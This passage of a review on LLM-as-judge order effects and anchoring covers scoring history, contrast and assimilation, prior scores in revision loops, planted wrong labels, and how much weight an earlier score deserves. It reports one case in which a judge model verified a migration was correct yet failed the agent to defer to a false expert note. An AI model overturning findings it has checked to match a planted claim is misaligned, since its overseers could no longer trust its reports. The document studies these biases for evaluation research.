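The session changed the general level of the scores in both orders, and it also seems to have changed which reports scored well. When Grok graded all 180 reports independently three times, the lowest intraclass correlation between any two runs was 0.67, and averages of three runs should agree more closely than single runs. The correlations in the table are all lower. However, Zhou and colleagues don't report how well repeated runs of the same session agreed. One unusual early grade could affect all later grades, so sessions may be less repeatable than independent grading, whatever the order.

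The p-value of 0.151 is weak evidence that order doesn't matter. Reversing the order gives most reports a different predecessor, which might raise some scores and lower others while leaving the overall level unchanged. The Wilcoxon test would not detect such shifts, and the correlation of 0.532 suggests they may have occurred.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether Grok could find the weak reports, those the teaching assistants had graded B or below. Independent grading put 41.67% of them in the bottom fifth of its ranking, compared with 33.33% in the ascending session and 25.00% in the descending one. These percentages fit 5, 4 and 3 reports out of 12, and a random ranking would put about 2.4 there. A difference of two reports is no larger than Grok's ordinary variation, since its three independent runs on the full set found 24.14%, 27.59% and 31.03% of the weak reports, which fits 7,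 8 and 9 out of 29. In the bottom 40% of the ranking, the descending session and independent grading each found 50% of the weak reports.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that history changed this model's scores, but little evidence that it made them worse. Zhou and colleagues tested history on only one model, and they don't report the direction in which earlier grades shifted later ones. One could estimate β from the scores they collected, using the independent scores as the baseline.

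### Distraction by a long context

As another explanation, Zhou and colleagues suggest that a long history may distract the model from the report it is grading. By the fiftieth report, the prompt contains 49 others. Distraction would make scores depend less on the current report, so γ would fall and the random error might grow, but β could be zero. The effect should also get stronger as the session gets longer.

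*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) provides some evidence against this explanation. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave yes-or-no verdicts on computer code, forum comments and meals. They judged each item both in a fresh conversation and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split. This history changed the majority verdict, taken over ten draws, in 15.3% of cases overall and in 29.3% of the code reviews. Repeated draws in a fresh conversation nearly always agreed, so chance probably explains only a small part of these changes. Five earlier answers had about as much effect as fifty, which is hard to explain by the length of the conversation.

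Temkit also replaced 50 evenly split verdicts with 50 factual questions and answers, such as the capital of France. The average shift in the code-review verdicts fell from 30 percentage points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B. This suggests that earlier judging affects later verdicts more than unrelated exchanges do. But the factual questions were much shorter than the code, so the control matched the number of exchanges but not their length. A session full of graduate reports is much longer than either, and distraction could still matter there.

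The direction of Temkit's effect is unclear. Temkit reports an overall shift towards "no", but its formula and individual examples imply a shift towards "yes". In a separate test, GPT-4.1 Nano's average probability of "yes" for code rose from 0.13 both after mostly "yes" answers and after mostly "no" answers. For that model, the presence of earlier verdicts may have mattered more than their content.

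### Direct measurements of the pull

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, measured how much each verdict depended on the previous one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches. Each batch contained all 30 proposals in a new random order, and the model judged them one after another.

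Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came just after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came just after an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9). Part of this gap could arise even if no verdict influenced another. If a judge always accepts the same 21 of 30 proposals, it accepts 20 of the other 29 after an acceptance (69.0%) and 21 of the other 29 after a rejection (72.4%). In a batch of 30, this effect can produce a gap of at most 3.4 points, so it can't explain all of Gemini's gap.

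A regression removes the problem by holding the quality of the current proposal fixed. Li and Ding used a version for yes-or-no verdicts:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ + β₁yₜ₋₁ + β₂yₜ₋₂ + β₃yₜ₋₃ + u

Here p is the probability of acceptance, θ is the proposal's quality as the judge sees it, each y is 1 if the judge accepted that earlier proposal and 0 if it rejected it, and u is the leniency of the batch. A further term allows for the first proposal in a batch, which has no predecessor. β₁ was negative for all three judges, indicating contrast. For Gemini, only the most recent verdict made a clear difference.

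The effect on a borderline proposal can be large. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the three coefficients were −1.055, −0.380 and −0.311. If a proposal has a 50% chance of acceptance after three rejections, its chance falls to 1 / (1 + e^1.055), or 26%, if the judge instead accepted the most recent of the three. After three acceptances, it falls to 15%. The chance changes much less for proposals that the judge nearly always accepts or rejects, so the average effect is smaller.

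Distraction by a long context can't explain this pattern on its own, because at any given position in the batch, the judge has seen the same number of proposals whether the last verdict was an acceptance or a rejection. Gemini's gap also persisted when Li and Ding examined each position separately.

These results suggest that recent verdicts matter most, but Temkit concludes that position is irrelevant. In Temkit's test, five "no" answers had the same effect whether they came at the start or end of a 50-turn conversation or were spread through it. However, the other 45 answers were evenly split between "yes" and "no", and an evenly split conversation alone shifted the same two models about as much. The five answers may have added nothing, in which case moving them could not have made a difference.

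An older experiment also found contrast, this time with scores. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, had models score the relevance of passages to a search query from 0 to 3. The test passages, which people had scored 2, followed either a set that people had scored 3 or a set that people had scored 0. With four passages in each part of the batch, GPT-4o's scores for the test passages averaged 1.08 after the highly relevant set and 1.67 after the irrelevant one, across ten queries. With eight in each part, they averaged 1.29 and 2.06. The prompt defined the scores in absolute terms, such as whether a passage contains the exact answer, so the neighbouring passages should have made no difference.

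The contrast effect was sometimes reversed. In the batches of 16, Llama 2 70B gave slightly higher scores after the highly relevant passages (1.75 against 1.70). GPT-4o also gave higher scores after such passages on one query in the shorter batches.

Neither experiment separates the effect of the earlier score from the effect of the earlier work. Chen and colleagues changed the passages, and in Li and Ding's batches the proposals the judge accepted were usually stronger. The contrast could therefore come from comparing each item with its neighbours, even if the judge ignores the scores it gave them.

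He and Liu (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, come closer to isolating the effect of the earlier verdict. Their models decided whether to admit a student after seeing another student's profile and a decision to admit or reject that student, which the experimenters had set. The effect on the second student's admission rate was 0.112 for GPT-4o, −0.243 for Llama 3 70B and only 0.008 for GPT-4o mini, so the same earlier decision pushed GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B in opposite directions. These models are from 2024, and a newer judge may not behave like any of them. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), which studies how a model's answers affect its later ones outside grading, likewise suggests that order effects can differ between models, releases of a model and system prompts.

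### Human markers and the order of the pile

Human markers also show both effects. In early experiments, people with little training showed contrast, giving average essays higher marks after poor essays than after good ones. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) found assimilation in 146,727 scores given by 88 experienced markers of an English examination in China. The markers used a 20-point scale, and the marking system distributed the essays at random.

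Their regression predicted each score from the share of high scores (16 or more) among the marker's previous nine, allowing for the student's results on other parts of the test. An essay that followed nine high scores got 1.79 points more than one that followed none. Nine in a row is rare, but an essay that followed four high scores still got 0.59 points more than one that followed a single high score. The effect of nine high scores ranged from almost zero for one marker to 4.5 points for another, and was generally smaller for more experienced markers. The regression allows for markers who are always lenient but not for temporary leniency, such as during one afternoon, which would also make neighbouring scores similar.

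Zhao and colleagues suggest that tired professionals working quickly tend towards assimilation because they make fewer deliberate comparisons between essays. The three judges that Li and Ding tested showed the opposite effect, so a correction designed for such markers would make the judges' errors worse.

Zhou and colleagues and Temkit both recommend grading each item in a new conversation. If that costs too much, grading the items several times in different random orders and averaging the results prevents any item from always following the same one. Li and Ding also tested the Williams Latin square, a more balanced arrangement in which every item appears equally often in each position and directly after each of the others. In simulations with six items, based on Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour, it raised the chance of identifying the best item by one to three percentage points over random orders.

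## An earlier score for the same piece of work

Rated examples and session histories contain scores for other work. Some systems also show the judge an earlier score for the piece it is about to grade, or for a previous draft of it. That score may be useful evidence (the next section discusses when it is reasonable to follow it), but it can also make the second judgment depend on the first.

### How an earlier score reaches the judge

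In a revision loop, one model writes a draft, a judge scores it, and the first model revises it until the score is high enough. The judge doesn't need its earlier scores for this to work. *RubricRefine* (2026), a method for improving code that calls software tools, scores each draft as

(s, f) = V(c, R)

where V is the judge, c is the current draft, R is the rubric, s is a score from 1 to 10 and f is written feedback. The feedback goes to the model that writes the next draft, and the judge starts again from the new draft and the rubric. But as Kapetanovic and colleagues point out, a system can also keep the earlier score as metadata and send it to the judge with the revised draft.

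In such a loop, the earlier score is usually a failing one, because work that passes leaves the loop. *JAF* (2026) describes a judge that accepts or rejects answers over several rounds and stops judging an answer once it meets the acceptance criterion.

Staged review can also anchor a second judge that sees the first one's verdict. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports a test in which older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, reviewed their own first verdicts. Nearly every combination of model and prompt did worse after the review, though GPT-4o's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.01. Anchoring may not be the cause, since the review prompt was also more complicated than the original.

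In relabelling projects, a model checks labels that a dataset already has. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), a model judged each logical formula in two datasets and proposed a replacement for any it rejected. The model sometimes rejected correct formulas, so seeing a label doesn't always lead a model to agree with it.

### Twenty texts with and without a failing score

Kapetanovic and colleagues at the communications company Infobip measured how an earlier score affected eight judges. They had GPT-5.2 write one answer to each of 20 tasks, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. They asked for "competent but not exceptional" work and replaced any answer that was uniformly excellent or poor. The judges scored the answers from 0 to 5, with decimals allowed and a pass mark of 4.0.

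Each judge scored each text under three conditions. The first prompt had no metadata, the second presented the text as a revision, and the third also gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score drawn at random from 0 to just under 3.99. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the score was random. Kapetanovic and colleagues made 100 calls for each combination of judge, text, condition and temperature (8 × 20 × 3 × 4), or 192,000 calls in total, of which 185,271 returned a usable score.

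The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Mean shift | 95% interval | Change in share accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.91 |
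| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.19 |

The intervals come from resampling the 20 texts, so they show how much each result depends on the choice of texts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a wide interval because its shift varied a lot between texts. Its scores were also more spread out than GPT-4.1's. Relative to that spread, GPT-4.1 had the larger shift, at 0.67 standard deviations compared with 0.44 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

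The mean shift predicts the change in acceptance poorly, because that change depends on how many scores lie close to 4.0. DeepSeek-R1's average fell almost four times as far as Gemma-2-9B's, but its acceptance rate fell less. The rise for Llama-3.1-8B is small enough that the choice of texts could explain it.

Model size doesn't explain the differences. Among the three Llama models, the smallest model's scores shifted the most and the mid-sized model's the least. Temperature made little difference either, with average shifts between −0.21 and −0.27 at all four settings. Task type mattered more. Averaged over the eight judges, scores fell by 0.34 for factual answers, 0.32 for summaries and 0.28 for creative writing, but by only 0.05 for code reviews. Kapetanovic and colleagues don't establish why code reviews differ.

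Scores near the top of a scale have more room to fall than to rise, which could produce a downward shift even if the number had no influence. To check this, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 combinations of judge and text with a baseline average from 3.0 up to 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23. Closeness to the top of the scale therefore can't explain the whole effect.

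The experiment has only one answer per task, so it provides little evidence of how judges would treat poor or outstanding work. Its judges are models from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for models from late 2026.

### Whether the size of the number matters

If the judge adjusts its score towards the earlier one, an earlier score of 1.0 should lower the new score more than an earlier score of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on a creative-writing text that had shown a strong effect. They set the temperature to zero and made 100 calls with no metadata, 100 with the revision notice, and 100 with each of the earlier scores 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9.

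The average score was 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with a prior score. Calling the text a revision therefore accounted for about a third of the total drop of 0.64.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also recorded the probability of each digit at the position where the score begins. With no metadata, GPT-4.1 gave "5" a probability of 0.926 and "4" a probability of 0.074. With a prior score in the prompt, the probability of "4" rose to 1.000 after rounding, and raising the prior score by a point changed that probability by only 0.0002. They describe this as a threshold-like pattern, in which the presence of the metadata moves the score but the prior score's value makes little difference.

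But the probe could have missed an effect of the value because it covered only the first digit. The average of 4.36 shows that GPT-4.1 often wrote decimals after the 4. The model could have given 4.2 after a prior score of 1.0 and 4.5 after 3.9 without changing the first digit. The probability of "4" was also so close to 1 that a further increase would barely show. If the odds in favour of "4" had risen from 5,000 to 1 to 50,000 to 1, the probability would appear as 1.000 in both cases.

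The same probe on three Llama models gave little support for a general threshold. The metadata had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. For Llama-3.2-3B, it lowered the average score by 0.12 and the probability of "4" by 0.019. Kapetanovic and colleagues count this as a partial replication because the probability fell by only 0.0085 for each point added to the prior score. But over the tested range of 2.9 points, that adds up to a drop of 0.025, which is more than the 0.019 drop from adding the metadata.

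GPT-4.1 clearly responded to the value of the prior score when Kapetanovic and colleagues repeated the test on a summary about relativity. This time they calculated the slope from the full scores, including decimals. The average score fell from 4.245 with no metadata to 3.817 with a prior score, and the anchor slope was 0.267. A straight line with that slope gives an average score of 3.42 after a prior score of 1.0 and 4.20, close to the baseline, after a prior score of 3.9.

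A simple equation separates the effect of the value from the effect of having any prior score:

new score = b + c + w(A − b)

Here b is the baseline score, A is the prior score, w is the anchor slope and c is a constant change that doesn't depend on the value of A. The four prior scores averaged 2.475, so

3.817 = 4.245 + c + 0.267 × (2.475 − 4.245)

and c is about 0.04. On this text, then, a pull towards the number is enough to account for the entire fall, provided that the response is roughly a straight line. The creative-writing text may not have been so different, since a slope in the decimals would not have appeared in the digit probabilities.

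### Step-by-step reasoning and a warning

Kapetanovic and colleagues used the relativity summary to test two additions to GPT-4.1's prompt. One required the model to analyse the answer against each criterion before scoring, and the other told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. The last two columns below come from straight lines with the reported slopes.

| Prompt | Average with no metadata | Average with a prior score | Mean shift | Anchor slope | Fitted score after 1.0 | Fitted score after 3.9 |
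|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 | 3.42 | 4.20 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 | 3.08 | 4.55 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 | 4.05 | 4.03 |

Neither the warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the mean shift. Step-by-step reasoning increased the shift by about half and nearly doubled the slope, so the judge's score depended more on the prior score. It also increased tokens per call by 18%, compared with 6% for the warning.

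With the warning, the value of the prior score no longer affected the new score, but the new score still fell by almost half a point whenever the metadata was present. Measuring only the slope would have made the warning appear to work.

The warning also raised the baseline from 4.245 to 4.500, even though that prompt contained no metadata to disregard. With a prior score, the warned judge's average was 0.20 below the original baseline, compared with 0.43 below for the original prompt. That comparison matters to a developer who wants scores to stay close to their usual level. In a revision loop where only second and later drafts carry metadata, the 0.46 gap between the warned judge's averages with and without a prior score matters more, because it puts revised drafts at a disadvantage to first drafts.

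### Relabelling with a wrong label in view

The same study tested whether an earlier verdict affects judgments about real data. It used 441 items from Infobip, drawn from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns comply with the rules. People had labelled each item compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, based on Llama-3-8B, had labelled 219 correctly and the other 222 incorrectly.

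GPT-4.1 first reviewed the 222 items that the classifier had labeled wrongly. It corrected 48 (21.62%) when the prompt included no earlier label, and 25 (11.26%) when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label. The number of items that kept the classifier's label rose from 146 to 181. Presenting the item as a revision without showing the label made almost no difference, with 51 corrections.

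Kapetanovic and colleagues took the 219 items that the classifier had labelled correctly, chose one of the two wrong labels for each, and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.26% to 68.49%. It gave the planted wrong label to 17 of the 167 items it had labelled correctly with no earlier verdict.

The counts show where the lost accuracy went.

| GPT-4.1's verdict on the 219 items | No earlier label | Wrong label in the prompt |
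|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 167 | 150 |
| The planted wrong label | 25 | 41 |
| The other wrong label | 27 | 28 |

Almost all of the increase in GPT-4.1's wrong labels went to the planted one. This suggests that the metadata pulled the model towards that particular label, since a general loss of accuracy should have made both wrong labels more common. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reports a similar effect when one model passes its answer to another, with the second model's answers moving towards the specific wrong answer in the message.

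When shown no earlier label, GPT-4.1 judged only 215 of the 441 items correctly across the two groups, slightly fewer than the classifier it was checking. A more accurate judge might be less influenced by an earlier label.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried the two prompt additions here as well.

| Prompt | Errors corrected: no label | Errors corrected: wrong label | Accuracy on the other items: no label | Accuracy on the other items: wrong label | Correct verdicts that became the planted label |
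|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.62% | 11.26% | 76.26% | 68.49% | 17 of 167 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 36.94% | 22.52% | 68.04% | 62.56% | 20 of 149 |
| Warning | 29.73% | 22.52% | 74.43% | 74.43% | 7 of 163 |

The warning worked better here than on the relativity summary. With the warning, the wrong label did not change accuracy on the 219 items, although the 95% interval allows for a change of about five points in either direction. The wrong label still reduced corrections on the 222 errors from 66 to 50.

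Step-by-step reasoning led GPT-4.1 to disagree with the classifier more often, so it corrected more of the classifier's errors but also rejected more of its correct labels. The planted label still reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 7.8 under the original prompt. That difference could be due to chance.

### A pull towards the number or a penalty for failing

The labelling test suggests anchoring, but the results of the main experiment with scores have other possible explanations. Every prior score was below the pass mark, so the judge may have marked the text down because it had failed before. The third prompt also added an attempt number and changed the layout of the metadata, so something other than the prior score may have caused the part of the drop that the revision notice doesn't explain. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They call the shift the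 total effect of the metadata, and say that separating the parts would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number.

Prior scores above the pass mark would help to tell the explanations apart. In this invented example, the baseline score is 4.2.

| Explanation | Prior score 1.0 | Prior score 3.9 | Prior score 4.1 | Prior score 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull towards the number (slope 0.25) | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
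| Penalty for having failed | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Reaction to any metadata | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Only a pull raises the score after a prior score of 5.0, and only a penalty for failing makes the score jump suddenly between prior scores of 3.9 and 4.1. GPT-4.1's results on the relativity summary resemble the first row, and those with the warning resemble the second or third. The two effects could also be mixed. For example, a judge might penalise a prior score of 1.0 more heavily than 3.9 because it is a worse failure, which would look like a pull if all the prior scores were failing ones.

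*Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, 2026) tested high scores as well as low ones. Preiss and Yang had language models review 98 health research papers from a British university on a scale of 1 to 4. In their main test, Llama-3.1-8B reviewed every paper with each of the four possible scores in the prompt, under three sampling settings. The prompt attributed the score to another model that had screened the paper.

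Higher supplied scores tended to produce higher final scores, with a correlation of 0.32. The two scores matched in 31.9% of reviews, which is a modest effect. Each paper appeared once with every possible score, so a judge that ignored the supplied score would match it 25% of the time. Supplied scores also raised final scores that had been too low. Supplying the human reviewers' own score corrected 31 of 68 such scores.

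Llama-3.1-8B was the judge whose scores hardly moved in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues. The difference may be due to the instructions, because Preiss and Yang's prompt told the model to treat the supplied score as a starting point and adjust it only on substantial evidence. A judge that stayed close to that score was therefore partly following the prompt.

More recent models also respond to earlier verdicts in both directions. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judges assessed whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as moving records into a database, and could use tools to inspect the result. Each judge assessed every item three times, and the majority verdict counted. The judge then repeated this process with a note added to the prompt, in which a domain expert confidently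 stated the opposite of that verdict. Automatic checks supplied the correct answer.

The table shows the share of correct verdicts that a false note overturned. About half of the items came from SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and the results on those items differ from the rest.

| Judge | All items: note of failure | All items: note of success | Without SWE-Bench-Verified: note of failure | Without SWE-Bench-Verified: note of success |
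|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43% | 25% | 55% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36% | 13% | 33% | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B | 23% | 28% | 55% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 12% | 29% | 12% |

Notes of success led every judge to pass some work that it had correctly failed, so general harshness can't explain these results. But on four of the five datasets, notes of failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes of success did. If the same is true of scores, a failing prior score may lower the new score more than an equally distant high score would raise it. The drops in score that Kapetanovic and colleagues measured would then be a poor guide to the effect of a high prior score.

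The expert's note was unusually forceful. Brown and colleagues also tried a casual one, in which the writer admitted to only skimming the work and thought the agent might not have finished. Averaged over the judges and datasets, the casual note overturned 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the expert's.

Brown and colleagues ran a further test that comes closer to the control missing from the study by Kapetanovic and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 examined failed attempts and marked which types of error were present from a fixed list of seven or nine. The researchers then added a note claiming that the attempt contained those types of error, and measured what share of the previously unmarked types the model now marked. If it had marked two of seven types and the note led it to mark three more, the effect would be 3/5, or 60%.

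| Source of the claim | Share of remaining error types marked |
|---|---|
| Domain expert | 79.8% |
| Reviewer | 68.5% |
| No source given | 61.9% |
| Automated checker | 53.5% |
| Earlier language-model judge | 38.1% |

A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a neutral note of the same length. For this judge, then, the effect depended on the content of the earlier verdict, not just the presence of an extra note. In revision loops and staged review, the earlier score often comes from another model, the source that had the smallest effect, though still a large one.

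Brown and colleagues also examined the cases in which a false note had changed a judge's verdict. A panel of three models, including Claude Opus 4.7 itself, compared each judge's work with and without the note. For the two Claude models, the panel found that in 67% to 75% of these cases the judge had investigated properly and reached the right conclusion, then reversed its verdict to agree with the note. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had moved to the new database as required, but failed the agent anyway, explaining that it was deferring to the expert.

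## Whether following a supplied score is an error

A judge that confirms a task was done correctly, then fails it out of deference to an expert, has made a mistake. Most cases are less clear, because an earlier score usually comes from a person or model that has read the same work, so it may reflect something the judge missed.

### How much weight an earlier score deserves

Suppose a piece of work has a true quality q on the marking scale. The judge's own reading, x, differs from q by a random error with variance u. The earlier score, y, differs from q by an independent random error with variance v. If the judge gives the earlier score a weight of w, its final score is

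(1 − w)x + wy

and the variance of its error is (1 − w)²u + w²v. This is smallest where its derivative, −2(1 − w)u + 2wv, equals zero, so the best weight is

w = u / (u + v)

If the errors have standard deviations of 0.6 for the judge's own reading and 0.8 for the earlier score, the variances are 0.36 and 0.64, and the best weight for the earlier score is 0.36. A judge that would have given 4.0 on its own should give 3.64 after seeing an earlier score of 3.0. The standard deviation of its error falls from 0.6 to 0.48, even though the earlier score is less reliable than its own reading.

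The weight w is also the anchor slope, so a slope above zero doesn't prove that a judge is making an error. The right slope depends on where the earlier score came from.

A random number contains no information about the work and deserves no weight. An earlier draft's score deserves less weight than a score for the same text, because the revision may have changed the quality. Let u be the variance of the judge's own error and v the variance of the supplied score's error. If the change in quality has variance r across pieces of work, the best weight for the earlier score is u / (u + v + r), after the judge adds the average improvement to it. The judge's score and the supplied score may also share errors, particularly when the same model produced both. If the two errors have covariance c, the best weight for the supplied score is (u − c) / (u + v − 2c).

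| Earlier score | Best weight |
|---|---|
| Same text, independent errors | 0.36 |
| Earlier draft, with changes in quality that have a standard deviation of 0.6 | 0.26 |
| Same text, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Same text, errors correlated at 0.75 | 0 |
| Random number | 0 |

Kapetanovic and colleagues supplied random prior scores, so the best weight to give them was zero. Their prompt presented the scores as genuine, however, so they don't claim that the models knowingly followed random values. GPT-4.1's slope of 0.267 on the relativity summary would have been the right weight for real scores with errors about 1.7 times as large as its own.

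A judge can't work out v from a single score, but a developer can estimate it by comparing a sample of earlier scores with careful human marks. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes a similar approach for a model that consults other models. Each consulted model starts with an estimated reliability of one half, and the system raises or lowers that estimate as it checks the model's answers.

### Counting the earlier score twice

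Even a judge that uses the best weight can cause problems if the software combines the scores again afterwards. Suppose a pipeline averages the earlier score with the judge's score, and its designer intends each reading to count for half. The judge's score already contains the earlier one, so the result is

½y + ½(0.64x + 0.36y) = 0.32x + 0.68y

The earlier score ends up with a weight of (1 + w) / 2, which is 0.68 here, instead of 0.5. This double counting removes most of the benefit of having two readings. The result's error has a standard deviation of 0.58, compared with 0.50 for a plain average of two independent readings and 0.60 for the judge's reading alone.

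Following a supplied score also hides disagreement. Some pipelines might send work to a person when two scores differ by more than a point. In this example, the difference between independent scores has a standard deviation of 1.0, so if the errors are normally distributed, about 32% of the work goes to a person. If the judge moves its score 36% of the way to the earlier one, the standard deviation falls to 0.64 and only 12% of the work goes to a person. The two scores agree more often even though neither has become more accurate.

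A developer can avoid both problems by showing the judge the earlier score and using the judge's output as the final score, or by hiding the earlier score and combining the two scores outside the prompt. The second option seems better in most cases, because the developer can set the weight and change it when the evidence about reliability changes.

### The human score as guidance

Preiss and Yang tested the most favourable case for guidance by supplying the human reviewers' own scores. They had Falcon3-10B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B review the 98 research papers.

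The table shows how often the judge's overall score matched the human score, which is the rounded average of two to four reviewers' scores. The order of the prompt's parts varied for the two smaller models.

| Judge | Place of the supplied score | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before the output format and the paper | 0.490 | 0.551 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Directly before the paper | 0.452 | 0.554 |
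| Llama-3.1-8B | After the paper | 0.571 | 0.772 |
| Falcon3-10B | Before the output format and the paper | 0.531 | 0.721 |
| Falcon3-10B | Directly before the paper | 0.622 | 0.796 |
| Falcon3-10B | After the paper | 0.473 | 0.667 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Before the output format and the paper | 0.639 | 0.844 |

Accuracy rose in every setting, but any pull towards the supplied score would have raised it, because that score was also the correct answer. A judge that copied the score without reading the paper would have been 100% accurate.

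The judges often gave a score different from the one supplied. In the test described earlier, where Llama-3.1-8B saw each of the four possible scores in turn, its final score matched the supplied one in only 31.89% of reviews. In other settings, the match rate reached 48.38%.

In the first test, the supplied score is always the human one, so the best weight to give it is 1. In the second, it takes all four values equally often for every paper, so it carries no information and the best weight is 0. For a given paper and supplied score, the prompt is identical in both tests, so the judge can't adjust the weight to suit the test. Any weight between 0 and 1 is therefore too low for the first test and too high for the second.

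Some of the score changes had nothing to do with the value of the supplied score. In the first row of the table, supplying the correct score fixed 69 of Llama-3.1-8B's 150 mismatches, but 51 of the 144 reviews that had matched the human score no longer did. A pull towards the correct score can't explain those new errors, which may come from random variation between reviews or from the other changes to the prompt. These could also account for some of the 69 corrections. Llama-3.1-405B was steadier, fixing 76 of 106 mismatches and making 16 new errors among the 188 reviews that had matched.

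Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy also depended on where the supplied score appeared. It rose by 20 percentage points when the score came after the paper, but by only 6 and 10 points in the two positions before it. Appearing later in the prompt doesn't make a score more reliable, so this model wasn't using it purely as evidence. Falcon3-10B's gains were similar in all three positions.

### Written reasons that change with the score

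The judges in this experiment wrote their reports before giving their scores, so the supplied score could influence their reasons before they chose a score. To check for this, Preiss and Yang used a smaller language model to label each sentence of Llama-3.1-8B's reviews, for example as describing a strength or a weakness. They then compared reviews written with and without the human score.

For papers the judge had originally underrated, the balance of strengths over weaknesses in the reviews rose by a median of 12.5 percentage points when guidance corrected the score, and by 2.2 points when the score stayed too low. For papers it had overrated, language about novelty or world-leading work fell by 6.4 points in reviews with corrected scores and rose by 4.3 points in reviews whose scores stayed too high.

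If the supplied score led the judge to write a more favourable report, the reasons in that report are partly a product of that score and do not independently support the new one. Someone who counts the supplied score, the new score and the favourable report as three pieces of evidence is counting the supplied score three times.

Preiss and Yang's comparison with the human reports shows that a judge can reach the right score without finding the right reasons. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rated how well each review covered the human reviewers' points, giving 1 for full coverage, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. Across all settings, average coverage of the human reviewers' criticisms was 0.240 in reviews whose scores guidance had corrected downwards and 0.204 in those whose scores remained too high. The corrected reviews covered criticisms of method less well, at 0.102 compared with 0.160. These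 figures depend on Qwen3-32B's judgment, which Preiss and Yang did not check against expert coding.

The link between reasons and scores may also partly reflect ordinary variation. A review that happens to be more positive will usually end in a higher score, with or without guidance. Preiss and Yang could test this with the reviews they generated under wrong scores. If a false score of 4 produces as much praise as a correct 4, the praise is weak evidence of the paper's quality.

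A changed rationale can still be useful when it points to something a reader can check, such as a missing control group that the first review overlooked. The missing control group is then the evidence, and the reader can confirm it without relying on either score.

### Whether the pull depends on reliability

If judges treat a supplied score as evidence, they should follow reliable sources more than unreliable ones. In the most precise test of this, *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) added hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions and measured how much each hint raised the log-odds of the named answer. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), so an increase of 2 raises a probability of 50% to 88%.

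A professor's hint had more effect than a friend's or a dog's, but even the dog's raised the log-odds by at least 2 on average in Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. A hint from a malicious actor trying to mislead the model still raised them by about 0.44 on average, enough to move an answer's probability from 50% to 61%.

Guo and colleagues also stated how often the source was right. If a source names the correct one of four answers with probability r, and otherwise picks a wrong one at random, its hint should change the log-odds by

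log(3r / (1 − r))

The log-odds of the named answer should not shift when the stated accuracy r is 25%, which is chance, and should fall when r is lower. Qwen and Gemma both moved towards the named answer even when the stated accuracy was 25% or 0%. Raising it from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89, but the increase was only 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. Both models made too little use of the stated accuracy, although they could move away from an answer, since "the answer is not (X)" lowered its log-odds by 3.1 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma.

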